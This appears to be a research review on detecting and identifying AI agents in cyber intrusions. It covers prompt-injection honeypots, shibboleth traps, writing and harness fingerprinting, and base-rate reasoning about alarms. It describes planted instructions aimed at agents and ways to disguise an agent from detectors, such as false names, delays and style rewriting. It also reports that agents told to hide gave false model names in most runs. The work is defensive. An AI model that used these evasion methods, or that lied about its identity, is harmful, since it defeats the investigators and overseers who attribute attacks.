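Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an early honeypot of this kind. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) modified Cowrie, a program that imitates a server accepting logins over SSH, the standard way to control a remote computer by typed commands. They put instructions for language models in the welcome message, in some files and in the output of common commands. This technique, known as prompt injection, involves placing text where a model will read it, in the hope that the model will obey.

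One instruction appeared in the output of `uname`, which identifies the operating system. It mentioned a secret command, `cat8193`, that needed the name of the first US president as a key. A model could easily supply "Washington", whereas an ordinary script would have no reason to run the command and no way to work out the key. If the visitor complied, the honeypot prompted it to reveal its operator's instructions.

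A person could pass this test too, so Reworr and Volkov also measured response times. Their own test agents, which ran on GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person could read the text and type an answer. Most scripts were just as fast, so the researchers needed both the planted instruction to rule out scripts and the response time to rule out people.

The honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts in about three months and, by January 2025, eight possible agents. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the project written when the honeypot had recorded slightly fewer attempts, lists seven visitors that passed only the instruction test and one that passed both tests. In one of the slower sessions, the gaps between commands often exceeded ten seconds. Reworr and Volkov suspect that this visitor was a person who followed the instructions in the text, though they can't rule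 out a slow agent.

By December 2025, the dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16.6 million attempts, 14 possible agents and three "confirmed" ones, meaning they had passed both tests. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report over 21 million attempts by early 2026, but no more possible or confirmed agents. The 14 detections came from only seven internet addresses, three of which accounted for ten detections, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate attackers.

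These counts are a poor estimate of how many agents visited. The honeypot missed any agent that ignored the planted text, and the 1.7-second threshold would exclude many current models. The timings from Xu and Li and from TraceLab showed that a model can need several seconds for one step, so an agent could obey every planted instruction and still be too slow for Palisade to confirm it.

### The canary in Sysdig's error message

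In the intrusion of 29 May 2026, Sysdig's researchers had planted an instruction in a server error message as a canary, an item that gives away anyone who uses it. The message referred to another address on the server, and the intruder's software sent a request there. Clark argues that a person looking through the response would skip such an instruction, and that only a program treating the whole response as authoritative would act on it.

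The request is good evidence that no person was reading the responses and typing each command. It is weaker evidence that the visitor wasn't a script, because some security scanners automatically visit every address they find in a response. Clark doesn't give the wording of the canary or the delay before the request. If following the canary had required some understanding, as Palisade's question about the president did, a scanner would be a much less likely explanation.

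Clark also reports that the intruder's terminal software echoed a directive hidden in control codes, which an ordinary terminal wouldn't have displayed. This shows that software was reading the raw data, but a script could do that without a model.

### Making the model's name a condition of entry

Developers increasingly train models to resist instructions that arrive in web pages and command output, so defenders have looked for tests that don't depend on the agent obeying such instructions. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents 15 techniques for detecting or disrupting attacking agents, most of which don't use prompt injection. Some use fake credentials designed to attract language models.

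Pasquini and colleagues went further by building services that require identifying information in exchange for something the agent is trying to obtain. They call these services shibboleth traps, after a biblical story in which the pronunciation of a word revealed where the speaker came from.

One trap is a fake server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) that offers the credentials for updating software at electricity substations. An optional MCP feature lets a server ask the visitor's model to write something. The trap makes this feature compulsory and requires the visitor to name the model that will do the writing. In one run, Mistral Medium 3.5 sent an empty request, received an error explaining what was missing, and gave its own name two seconds later.

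In 32% of runs on the three traps that prompt for a name, the agent gave at least one false name, usually a placeholder or the name of a retired model such as GPT-4o. The traps reject common false names and prompt the agent again. They never show an example of a valid answer, because agents tend to copy examples.

An agent may therefore give several names, and the defender has to choose one. Pasquini and colleagues use the first valid name, which must have the right format, refer to a language model and not be on a list of common false names they compiled before the evaluation. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the names of six older models before its own. Grok 4.6 once sent 123 requests under 41 different names, some spelled several ways, and only one request used its true name. The first valid name identifies the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for the first name of any kind.

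The rule can fail if an operator tells an agent to give the name of a different current model. Pasquini and colleagues tested this tactic separately.

They also compared the MCP trap with ordinary prompt injection. Five models attacked three versions of the server. One required a name, and the other two contained a planted message asking the agent to send its name to an address. The models gave their true name in 14 of 15 runs when the server required it, and in none of the 30 runs with the planted message.

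The agents did send 27 messages to that address, but these were empty or contained a placeholder or a false name that the planted text had suggested. So the injection could still have revealed that an agent was probably present, but not which model it used.

The planted message's main disadvantage was that it revealed the trap. When Pasquini and colleagues examined the agents' suspicions, they excluded runs in which the agent had already seen the word "trap" in the name of the lab's own server. In all 21 remaining runs with a planted message, the agent recognised the message as prompt injection, and in 12 it then called the server a honeypot or trap. The agents kept attacking but warned their operators. No agent treated the required name as hostile during the attack.

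### Comparing what agents write

Once an agent has given a name, it has to write something to get the credentials. The MCP trap requires an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to reverse the update. Another trap, which uses A2A (a protocol for communication between agents), imitates an office that approves technical changes. It requires four pieces of writing, including an implementation plan and a notice to the control room.

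Pasquini and colleagues identify models by the way they write these texts. Their classifier divides each text into fragments of two to five characters and counts them, giving more weight to fragments that are rare in other texts. It averages the counts over everything the agent wrote in the session, which produces a list of numbers, *f*. Each known model *m* has a similar list, *T<sub>m</sub>*, averaged over earlier sessions. The classifier subtracts the average for all the known sessions, *μ*, from both lists and chooses the model with the highest value of

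cos(*f* − *μ*, *T<sub>m</sub>* − *μ*).

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose there are only two fragments, and an agent's figures for them are 0.2 and 0.1 above average. Model A's figures are 0.3 and 0.1 above average, while model B's are 0.1 below and 0.2 above. The similarity to model A is (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (√0.05 × √0.10), or about 0.99. The similarity to model B is 0, so the classifier chooses model A.

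The combined method uses a valid declared name if there is one and the writing otherwise. The evaluation covered 15 models, so guessing would be right about 7% of the time:

| Evidence | MCP trap | A2A trap |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name alone | 88% | 90% |
| Writing alone, familiar tasks and harnesses | 45% | 54% |
| Writing alone, new task | 36% | 54% |
| Writing alone, new harness | 41% | 51% |
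| Combined, across all three tests | 90–91% | 92% |

The declared names account for nearly all of the combined accuracy, and the writing adds only two or three percentage points. Writing alone is still far more accurate than guessing, but it works much better for some models than others. Across the traps, it identified Grok 4.6 in 81% of runs but GLM-5.3 in only 21%.

Writing also seems to remain a better identifier than clicks and timings when the harness changes. Lugoloobi and colleagues' browser classifier did no better than guessing on a new harness, whereas accuracy from writing fell by only three or four points. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the number of candidates differed, but it makes sense that the harness would affect a model's prose less than the speed and type of its actions.

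Pasquini and colleagues call the writing classifier open-set because they can add a new model by storing a few of its sessions, without retraining. But the classifier always chooses the most similar known model, so it can't detect that a session came from none of them. A declared name can reveal an unfamiliar model. In a small live deployment, for example, a trap identified a visitor as DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which had been in the experiments.

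The accuracy figures may be somewhat optimistic for other models. Pasquini and colleagues tested the traps on new attacks, but they had refined the trap designs using simulated attacks by five of the same 15 models, the five that were hardest to identify.

The evaluation also included no people or scripts, and the classifier would attribute a person's log entry to a model too. Writing speed can help distinguish a model from a person or script. In one session on an earlier version of the MCP trap, Kimi K3 sent a 61-word account of safety checks 4.7 seconds after submitting its previous text. A person couldn't have written it that fast, and a script could have had it ready only if its author knew what the trap would ask for. A quick, relevant answer to a new request is much better evidence of a model than a separator or a capped command.

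### Shell commands that nobody analysed

A third trap is closer to the intrusions that Sysdig investigated. It imitates a server with SSH access and includes a request for visitors to state their model and harness by running a command, `node-access`. The "first valid name" rule identified the model in 84% of runs, and the declared harness was correct in 81%.

This trap also records every shell command in full, but Pasquini and colleagues haven't yet tried to identify models from those commands. Their headline figure of 90–92% comes from names and prose on the other two traps, so it isn't evidence that capped output, separators or batching can identify a model. The recordings could help test that, because the researchers know which model and harness produced each session.

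### Provoking the harness

Pasquini and colleagues built a fourth trap, for harnesses, that requires no declaration or prose. It imitates a system for updating software on many remote machines, after an update has failed on some of them. A log on the system leaks three credentials, any of which grants access.

Some harnesses mask secrets in command output before the model reads it, and they differ in what they mask:

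| Credential | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Visible | Masked | Visible | Visible |
| Two-part access token | Masked | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Three-part access token | Masked | Masked | Visible | Visible |

If the agent logs in with the complete three-part token, it is probably not using Hermes Agent or OpenClaw. If it tries a shortened credential, the way the credential was shortened can show which harness masked it.

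The next probe tests time limits by having the trap wait 150 seconds before answering the agent's request to retry the failed update. A harness that stops slow commands will close the connection when its limit expires. One that moves slow commands to the background will leave the connection open while the model does other work, so the trap will receive new requests in the meantime.

The last probe tests whether the harness runs tool calls in parallel. The update's retry instructions require the agent to check each failed machine first, and the trap takes a second or two to respond to each check. If the model outputs four of these calls at once, some harnesses send them all immediately, while others wait for each response before sending the next.

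The method keeps only the harnesses that fit the results of every probe. Pasquini and colleagues wrote their rules before the test, based on the source code of about 20 harnesses. The rules identified the correct harness in 92% of runs, compared with 25% for guessing among the four harnesses in the test.

Firm evidence settled only 44% of runs. Another 47% depended on weaker signs that the model could have produced itself, such as by setting its own time limit or running commands in the background. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so its result may partly reflect the model rather than the harness.

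These probes can't establish that a harness is present, because a person who copied the full three-part token by hand would produce the same first result as OpenCode or Claude Code. The probes also depend on default settings that a software update or a careful operator could change.

### Audits in which the tester sets the task

In two other methods, the tester gives the agent its task, so they are suitable for checking a supplier's model but not for investigating an intrusion.

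In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) tell an agent to copy awkward strings exactly into a tool call, such as an identifier containing an invisible character. Models divide text into tokens in different ways, and some make an error that causes the tool to reject the call. The researchers then examine how the model tries to correct the error. Llama 3 8B often cut the string short and failed again, whereas the larger Llama 3 70B more often wrote the special characters in a form the tool accepted.

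AgentTrace identified the right model among six in 96.0% of trials with 50 strings, 92.8% with ten and 65.2% with one, compared with 17% for guessing. Telling apart models that divide text identically required the order of their corrections, because their first errors did not help. But the six models were all old by late 2026 and ran in the same harness. The method also needs a tool that checks its input strictly and returns informative errors.

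LIDAR, the method in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, uses three small programming tasks, each in two versions. In one task, the agent fixes a bug, and the second version adds an instruction to run the tests. In another, a temporary fault makes the first test run fail in the second version. In the third, a test contradicts the written requirements in only one version. LIDAR compares how the agent checks its work, recovers from the fault and resolves the contradiction.

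Across 24 models and three harnesses, LIDAR identified the right model in 91% to 99% of closed-set tests, where guessing would be right about 4% of the time. It did worse in the open-set test, where it identified the right model for 71% to 76% of samples from known models and mistook 12% to 15% of samples from unknown models for known ones. Nobody has tested LIDAR on an unknown harness.

### Agents that recognise a trap or never reach it

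A planted test can fail because the agent recognises it. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports that telling an attacking agent what signs to look for raised the share of honeypots it identified from 19% to 97%, while the agent mistook a real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time.

An agent that recognises one decoy can still fall for another. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had the agent ARTEX attack web applications that contained planted secrets. Although ARTEX had instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, it reported a fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those, it labelled something else in the same report as a decoy.

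More capable models may be harder to fool. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes 773 simulated attacks by seven models on systems with various traps. When all the traps were active, four models reached none of their objectives in 40 runs, while OpenAI's Astra reached at least one in eight of its ten runs. These traps were meant to mislead agents rather than identify them. Tracebit sells this kind of defence, but it says that more capable models are harder to deceive and expects research on such traps to end up in training data.

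Pasquini and colleagues also expect each trap to become less effective as information about it spreads, so they automated the design process. A model builds a trap and agents attack it. The system then asks the agents whether they suspected anything and uses their answers to revise the trap.

A trap, however convincing, works only if the agent touches it. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) placed decoys beside a real weakness, a debugging page that revealed a real access key. In two sessions, an agent running a small model used the real key to copy the protected records in six requests, without trying any decoy. Ghifiardi then replaced the real key with a planted one and told an agent running an even smaller model where to look. The agent used the planted key in 19 of 20 sessions.

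Planted credentials can also catch the wrong visitor. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key but used the "leaked" one instead and lost its access. In a trial with no models, four scripted attackers set off the same defence. The use of a planted key can show that a visitor went where it shouldn't have, but not whether that visitor was an agent or a script.

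## How concealment and imitation change the results

In most of the experiments described so far, the agents had no reason to hide. An intruder's agent may have a reason to, and a person may want investigators to blame an agent that wasn't there. Concealment can make a detector miss an agent or identify the wrong model, and imitation can make it report an agent when a person or a script was acting.

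Researchers have measured some kinds of concealment, mainly on websites and in written text. Nobody appears to have tested how well agents can hide caps, separators and batching, or how well people can fake them.

### What each kind of evidence costs to change

An agent's operator can change some kinds of evidence with almost no effort, while changing others would slow the agent down or require different software. No study has directly compared how hard each kind is to change, so the ranking below is a judgement based on how agents work.

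| Evidence | What would have to change | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | An instruction or a setting | Almost none |
| Surface formatting, such as caps and separators | The model's instructions or the harness | Small, though the habits save time and context |
| Timing | The gaps between actions | A slower agent |
| Choice of actions | The procedure the agent follows | Possibly worse results |
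| Limits built into the harness | Its settings or code, or the choice of harness | Engineering work and a risk of faults |

Declared names are unreliable even when nobody is trying to hide. In the main evaluation by Pasquini and colleagues, 7,854 (46%) of the 16,925 declarations their traps received gave a name other than the agent's own. On the web, a visiting program names itself in a line of text called the user-agent header, which its operator can set to anything. *Whose Agent Are You?* mentions false headers when explaining why existing checks are incomplete.

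Surface formatting can also change without intent to deceive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 almost stopped reading files with `sed -n` in Claude Code.

Telling a model to behave differently doesn't directly change the limits in its harness. Pasquini and colleagues tested masking, time limits and parallel calls with their trap, and they list several other traces of a harness. Harnesses differ in where they cut long output, whether they remove invisible characters, how they retry a refused download, and when they discard old results that the model may then have to fetch again.

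A model can still obscure some of these traces by accident. In the harness test, the firm evidence was correct whenever it was conclusive, but the weaker signs failed in three runs because of the model's behavior. None of those agents was trying to disguise its harness, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work against one that was.

### Delays and a standard procedure

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested two ways of making a browsing agent harder to identify. They wanted to protect the agent's user from hostile websites, which could recognise the agent's model and choose an attack that works on it. The results are also useful for investigating intrusions, because a disguised agent is equally hard to classify whether its user is avoiding an attack or carrying one out.

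One experiment added random delays between the agent's actions, which substantially reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on sessions without them. Retraining the classifier on delayed sessions restored most of the lost accuracy. The paper shows these scores on a graph but doesn't list the exact values.

Five-second delays disguised the agents' rhythm but not their other habits, so the retrained classifier relied less on timing and more on where the agents clicked and how much of their typing consisted of keys such as Enter and Backspace.

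The other experiment, which the paper calls prompt normalisation, gave every model the same shopping procedure. It prescribed, among other things, one short search to begin with, a check of the results in order, and one action at a time. Four models followed it in the Browser Use harness. The table gives the classifier's macro-F1, where guessing would score about 0.25:

| Training data | Tested on ordinary sessions | Tested on standard-procedure sessions |
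|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions | 0.917 | 0.443 |
| Standard-procedure sessions | Not reported | 0.955 |
| An equal mix | 0.889 | 0.910 |

The standard procedure cut the original classifier's score by about half, though it still did better than guessing. Retraining raised the score slightly above its starting point, so the procedure hadn't made the models behave alike. It may have made each model more consistent across sessions, which would help a classifier tell them apart. A classifier trained on sessions with and without the procedure did nearly as well as the specialised ones, so a website wouldn't need to know in advance which visitors were using it.

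This was a small test with one set of tasks, and it depended on the models following written instructions. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test a harness that imposed the same timing and sequence of actions on every model. Such a harness might remove differences that instructions leave in place. Neither experiment included human visitors, so the results don't show whether an agent with delayed or standardised actions could pass for a person.

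### Why retraining needs labelled examples

Retraining works if concealment changes the models' behaviour but leaves differences between them. For instance, in the invented example, model A uses more caps and separators than model B. Its median gap is also shorter, at six seconds, compared with nine for model B, with a usual variation of two seconds.

The example session by model A had a gap of eight seconds, and its distance was 2.5 from model A's average and 5.5 from model B's. If the operator added five seconds to every gap, these distances would grow to 5.0 and 7.0. The classifier would still choose model A, but a rule that rejected anything more than 4 from every known model would label the session unknown.

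Now suppose the defender retrains the classifier on sessions with the same delay. The average gaps become 11 seconds for model A and 14 for model B, and the session's distances return to 2.5 and 5.5. The delay no longer changes the result because it affects both models equally.

Retraining would not help if both models stopped using caps and separators altogether. The session would then have neither, and its gap would be eight seconds. The original classifier would put it 9.5 from model A and 2.5 from model B, and confidently name the wrong model. A retrained classifier could compare only timing, so it would put the session 1.0 from model A and 0.5 from model B, and again name the wrong model.

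The recovery that Lugoloobi and colleagues measured suggests that their delays and standard procedure mostly shifted the models' behaviour without erasing the differences between them. But to benefit from this, a defender needs sessions recorded under the same concealment, each labelled with the model that produced it. The researchers had such sessions because they added the delays, wrote the procedure and ran the models themselves.

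Retraining the classifier on 14 models takes about three seconds, but collecting the main set of sessions took about three days and cost $2,890 for the models that the researchers accessed through outside services. A defender could collect fewer sessions, since about a third of the main set was enough to train a strong classifier.

Retraining the classifier on disguised sessions could be practical if attackers used a widely available concealment tool, because the defender could run the tool with known models to produce labelled examples. It is much harder if an intruder uses private instructions. The investigator may have only a few sessions, and may not know which model produced them or that they were disguised. Using the classifier's own predictions as labels could train it to repeat its mistakes.

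Investigators sometimes obtain labels later, for example by finding the attacker's files, but by then the operator may have changed the instructions or the model. For a first encounter with an unfamiliar disguise, the fall to 0.443 is therefore a better guide than the recovery to 0.955, although neither score comes from an intrusion.

### Giving a false name

Pasquini and colleagues tested an easier kind of concealment on their A2A trap, the imitation office that approves technical changes. They told six models never to reveal their identity and to give the name of a particular other model instead. The same models also attacked the trap on the same task without this instruction.

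The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs and their own in the other 8%. The effect depended on which evidence the researchers used:

| Method | No instruction to hide | Told to give a false name |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 95% | 8% |
| Writing | 81% | 77% |
| Combined, original rule | 100% | 8% |
| Combined, revised rule | 100% | 79% |

The original combined method failed because it accepted any valid name regardless of the writing. The revised method accepts a name only if the classifier already has writing samples from that model. Otherwise, it uses the writing.

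The revised rule always rejected the three false names in this test because they all belonged to real models outside the 15 for which the researchers had samples. An operator who chose the name of one of those 15 models would probably defeat the rule. The rule also means that declarations can no longer reveal an unfamiliar model.

If a defender instead checked whether the declared name matches the model suggested by the writing, honest agents would fail almost half the time. Across all 15 models, the writing classifier was right in only 54% of runs on this trap, even with familiar tasks and harnesses.

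The 81% baseline was higher because the false-name test used only six models and one task, all familiar to the classifier. The small drop to 77% shows that the instruction had little effect on how these models wrote, but not that a classifier would identify 77% of agents in an intrusion.

The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if an agent tried to disguise its style. The models had to hide their names, including in their prose, but they could write their plans and notices as usual. An agent told to imitate another model's wording, or one whose operator rewrote its text before sending it, might be much harder to identify.

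### Models posing as GPT-4o

Text was much less useful for identifying models when Zhao and colleagues told five open models to claim to be GPT-4o and hide their real identities. A conventional stylometric classifier, which used words and short sequences of text, picked the right model out of six in only 29.6% of trials, compared with about 17% for guessing.

The classifier recognised the real GPT-4o in 94% of trials, but its published scores imply that only about a third of the sessions it attributed to GPT-4o came from that model. The rest came from other models imitating it. The test therefore measured false attribution when models imitate each other, but not when people or scripts imitate a model.

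Zhao and colleagues' own method, which uses the order in which a model corrects its errors, was 96.0% accurate in tests with this same disguise. Counting the same corrections but ignoring their order gave 77.0%. The full method also stayed above 94% when a prompt strictly controlled the output format. The models still recovered from errors in characteristic ways when they claimed a different name or followed a different format.

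The method can still be affected by concealment. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that software between the model and the tool could correct some of these errors before anyone saw them. The dishonest supplier they had in mind doesn't control that software, but an intruder does.

The two studies differ on how well text identifies a model posing as another, probably because they collected different kinds of text. An agent copying an exact string into a tool call has little choice of wording, while one writing an implementation plan makes hundreds of such choices. The studies also tested different models, and those that posed as GPT-4o were older. Shell commands allow more choice than copied strings but much less than prose, so neither result applies directly to caps and separators.

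Altering text doesn't necessarily hide its source. White and colleagues altered conversations in a test of whether a classifier could recognise an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions its operator gives it. With one pair of models, the alterations changed AUROC by less than 0.03 and F1 by less than 0.04. However, the test was about identifying an agent's instructions, not its underlying model.

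Further training could disguise a model more thoroughly than instructions can. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* cites GhostPrint, a method a provider can use to train a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint. This is one reason to treat a behavioural match as evidence, but not proof, of which model is running.

### Disguised prose and code

People defeated stylometry, the identification of authors by their writing style, well before AI agents existed. In 2012, Michael Brennan, Sadia Afroz and Rachel Greenstadt reported experiments in which volunteers with no background in stylometry spent a little time trying to hide their own style or imitate that of the novelist Cormac McCarthy. When the volunteers hid their style, several identification methods did no better than guessing. Imitation succeeded up to 67% of the time, depending on the method. The machine translation available then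 did not disguise style effectively.

In another 2012 study, the same three researchers found that disguise can itself be detected. Their classifier distinguished disguised from ordinary writing with an F1 of 96.6%. Someone who can't identify an author may therefore still be able to tell that the writing is disguised. But this classifier was trained on labelled examples of disguised writing, the same advantage that the retrained browser classifiers had.

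Researchers later found similar weaknesses in methods that identify programmers from their code. In 2018, Lucy Simko, Luke Zettlemoyer and Tadayoshi Kohno showed that people who weren't experts in such methods could forge another programmer's style well enough to fool a leading classifier. They also considered that someone might do this to shift blame.

In 2019, Erwin Quiring, Alwin Maier and Konrad Rieck built software that disguised who wrote a program by rewriting the code without changing what it did. On code by 204 programmers, it reduced the accuracy of two authorship identification methods from over 88% to 1%. It could also make code resemble the work of a chosen programmer.

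The volunteers in 2012 attempted a fuller disguise than the agents in the false-name test, because they deliberately changed how they wrote. Language models can now rewrite prose and code on request, so changing style takes far less effort than it did then. An agent that was recognised under a false name might therefore not be recognised if it also changed its style. But the older results concern people and conventional programs, so we can't use them to predict how much accuracy a detector of agents would lose.

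### Hiding caps, separators and batching

No published experiment appears to have tested a detector on agents told to conceal these three habits. Trace reached 98% accuracy on shell commands, but with agents that weren't hiding. The false-name test covered names and prose, not shell commands.

A detector based mainly on these habits would probably become much less accurate if operators tried to evade it. Instructions and harnesses already change how agents format commands, and Sysdig's list of the signs it looks for has been public since May 2026. This is an inference, and the browser experiments don't show how much accuracy would fall, because they measured clicks, key presses and timing.

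Concealment might weaken the detector less if it also considered the order of an agent's actions, its response to errors, and how it used earlier results. An agent can stop printing dashes without changing what it does next. It may also slip back into its old habits during a long session, much as some agents gave their real names despite instructions not to. However, a person or script can occasionally cap output or print a separator too, so one lapse would be weak evidence that an agent is acting.

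To measure the effect, researchers could add three groups to the server experiment outlined earlier: agents told to avoid their usual formatting, people told to imitate agents, and scripts with extra separators. They would first test a detector trained only on undisguised sessions, then retrain it on some of the disguised sessions and test it on a type of disguise left out of the training data. The last test matters most to an investigator because a new intruder may not use a familiar disguise.

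The researchers should also record whether the agents still completed their tasks, how long they took and how many tokens they used. A disguise that kept an agent from finishing its task would be less of a concern than one that added only a few seconds.

### Copying an agent's habits

Anyone can copy the commands that security companies publish, so a person or a script could deliberately match several formatting signs of an agent.

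No publicly documented intrusion appears to involve a person or script posing as an agent, but there are plausible motives. An intruder might want an attack to resemble an AI test that went wrong, like the one at Hugging Face. An employee might copy confidential files and blame a coding agent that uses the same login. The employee's commands and the agent's could have the same account name and source address on the server.

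Attackers have left false clues in other kinds of intrusion. Olympic Destroyer, the malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics, contained technical details copied from tools used by Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. The security company Kaspersky found that the copied details didn't match the program's actual code. The US and British governments later attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence.

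Inconsistent behavior might expose a person or script imitating an agent. A script could print agent-like headings but keep repeating a failed command when a model would probably correct the error. A person might copy the formatting but take minutes to react to a simple result. These checks can't settle every case, because agents also repeat mistakes and wait for people to approve their actions.

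Quick, suitable responses to unexpected requests are harder to fake than formatting, and the easiest way to produce them is to use a real agent. An investigator would then be right to conclude that a model had composed the commands, but might be wrong to blame the agent if a person had told it what to do.

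## How much a match proves

A detector can catch nearly every agent and still raise mostly false alarms. How far to trust an alarm depends partly on the base rate, the share of checked sessions that are run by agents. The worked examples below use illustrative numbers because most published error rates come from websites and coding projects, not shell commands.

### When agents are rare

Suppose a company's servers handle 10,000 sessions a day. Unauthorised agents run 20 of them, and people and scripts run the rest. A detector catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions. It therefore flags 19 agents and about 100 other sessions, so about 16% of its alarms are correct.

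With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would wrongly flag only about ten sessions, and about 66% of its alarms would be right. If it caught all 20 agents but still wrongly flagged 1% of other sessions, the share of correct alarms would rise only from 16% to 17%.

Axelsson (1999) made this argument about intrusions in general in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would have to wrongly flag no more than about one record in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be right, and Axelsson expected staff to stop paying attention to them.

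The base rate of AI agents depends on where the detector runs. Palisade's honeypot recorded eight possible agents in 8.1 million attempts, or about one in a million. If those were the only agents, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would have raised about 81,000 false alarms.

An investigator who already knows that a session was an intrusion can use a different base rate, the share of such intrusions that agents carry out. If that share were one in five, an alarm from the same detector would be right 96% of the time. But the true share is hard to find out. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) cites a security practitioner who said that security teams don't record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing makes no difference to stopping it.

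### When most agents have permission

Now suppose that authorised agents, such as employees' coding assistants, run 2,000 of the 10,000 sessions. The detector flags them at the same 95% rate, because they work in the same way as the unauthorised ones:

| Who ran the session | Sessions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised agents | 20 | 19 |
| Authorised agents | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| People and scripts | 7,980 | About 80 |
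| Total | 10,000 | About 1,999 |

The detector is very good at finding agents, and 96% of its alarms concern one. But only about 1% concern an unauthorised agent. Eliminating false positives would still leave that share at about 1%, because it would remove only the 80 alarms about people and scripts. The detector identifies agents, but the company wants to know whether an agent had permission, which Canale and Soulis describe as a matter of identity and policy, not behaviour.

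Authorised agents could plausibly be this common. Canale and Soulis cite an estimate that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects already use coding agents, though the share of sessions run by agents may differ.

Security teams have the same problem with ordinary alarms. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre. Only 0.01% were associated with successful attacks, while 49% were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. For example, an organisation may keep an outdated version of Java because an old system needs it. At least another 27% of alerts came from failed attacks.

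### What one sign adds

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. For a sign of an agent, it is the share of agent sessions with the sign divided by the share of other sessions with it. Renooij (2016), in *Evidence Evaluation*, gives the rule for using it:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

In the first example, the odds that a session came from an agent were 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 95% / 1% = 95, so it raises the odds to 95 to 499. That is a probability of 16%, the same as before.

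The ratio depends on what the agent is being compared with. In the invented figures used earlier, caps appear in 80% of agent sessions, 5% of human sessions and 60% of script sessions, so the ratio is 16 for an agent against a person but only about 1.3 for an agent against a script.

People easily confuse the chance of seeing the evidence if a person was acting with the chance that a person was acting if we see the evidence. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and evidence*, call this the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose 20 of 10,000 sessions came from agents, and a combination of signs appears in only one in 1,000 of the sessions by people and scripts. About ten of those 9,980 sessions would have the combination, compared with at most 20 agent sessions, so the chance that a session with those signs came from an agent is at most about two in three, not 99.9%.

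Mortera and Dawid discuss an English trial in which a jury convicted a mother of murdering her two baby sons. A medical witness had put the chance of two natural deaths in such a family at 1 in 73 million. Even if this figure had been right, it wouldn't have been the chance that she was innocent. The figure was also unsound, because the witness got it by squaring the chance of one such death, 1 in 8,543, as though the two deaths were independent. A shared genetic or environmental cause could have made a second death much more likely.

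### Why five signs may count as one

The five formatting signs in Clark's argument may share a single cause. One harness instruction could produce all five in an agent's commands, and one copied template could produce all five in a script. The argument would be strong if the signs were independent.

Suppose each sign appears in 60% of agent sessions and 10% of other sessions, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 6. If the signs are independent within each group, all five together have a ratio of 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 7,776. The table compares this with two other possibilities, keeping the frequency of each sign the same and starting from odds of 1 to 499:

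| How the signs occur | Agent sessions with all five | Other sessions with all five | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 7.8% | 0.001% | 7,776 | 94% |
| Independently, except that one other session in 1,000 uses a template with all five | 7.8% | 0.101% | 77 | 13% |
| Always together | 60% | 10% | 6 | 1.2% |

In the last row, the first sign already implies the other four, so they add no evidence. The middle row may be more realistic. There, a rare template raises the share of other sessions with all five signs by only a tenth of a percentage point, but it reduces the likelihood ratio a hundredfold.

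Dependence between the signs can also make the evidence stronger. If a harness instruction produced all five signs together in 60% of agent sessions, but the signs stayed independent in non-agent sessions, the ratio would be 60,000. Renooij notes that errors from ignoring dependence can partly cancel out. Without counts of how often the signs occur together in each group, an investigator can't tell whether multiplying their separate ratios overstates or understates the evidence.

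Clark argues that all five signs suit commands whose output another program will read, which suggests that the signs are related. A script that passes its output to a program might have several of them for the same reason.

Evidence from a separate source, such as a quick answer to a planted request, adds more because a template that supplied the formatting couldn't also supply the answer.

Likelihood ratios may also fall over time. People who copy commands from agents may start adding `2>&1 | head -20` to commands they write themselves, and a script that an agent wrote may keep its formatting for years. No study appears to have measured this. If a sign went from appearing in 10% of other sessions to 30%, its likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to 2, even if nobody was deliberately imitating an agent.

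### What "autonomous" means

Even conclusive evidence that a model composed the commands wouldn't show how much a person was involved. Anthropic uses "autonomy" for the degree to which an agent works without human direction and oversight, and regards it as a feature of how people use the agent in a particular setting, not a fixed property of the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly treats autonomy as a harness setting that an operator can adjust for each task and tool.

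Suppose a model proposes `cat ~/.pgpass 2>/dev/null`, the command that revealed the database password in Sysdig's case. The server would record the same command in each of these arrangements:

| What the person does | What the timing might look like | Where to find evidence of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Pastes commands from a chatbot | Pauses for reading and copying | Chat history |
| Approves each command | Pauses, though quick approvals may not stand out | Approval records in the harness |
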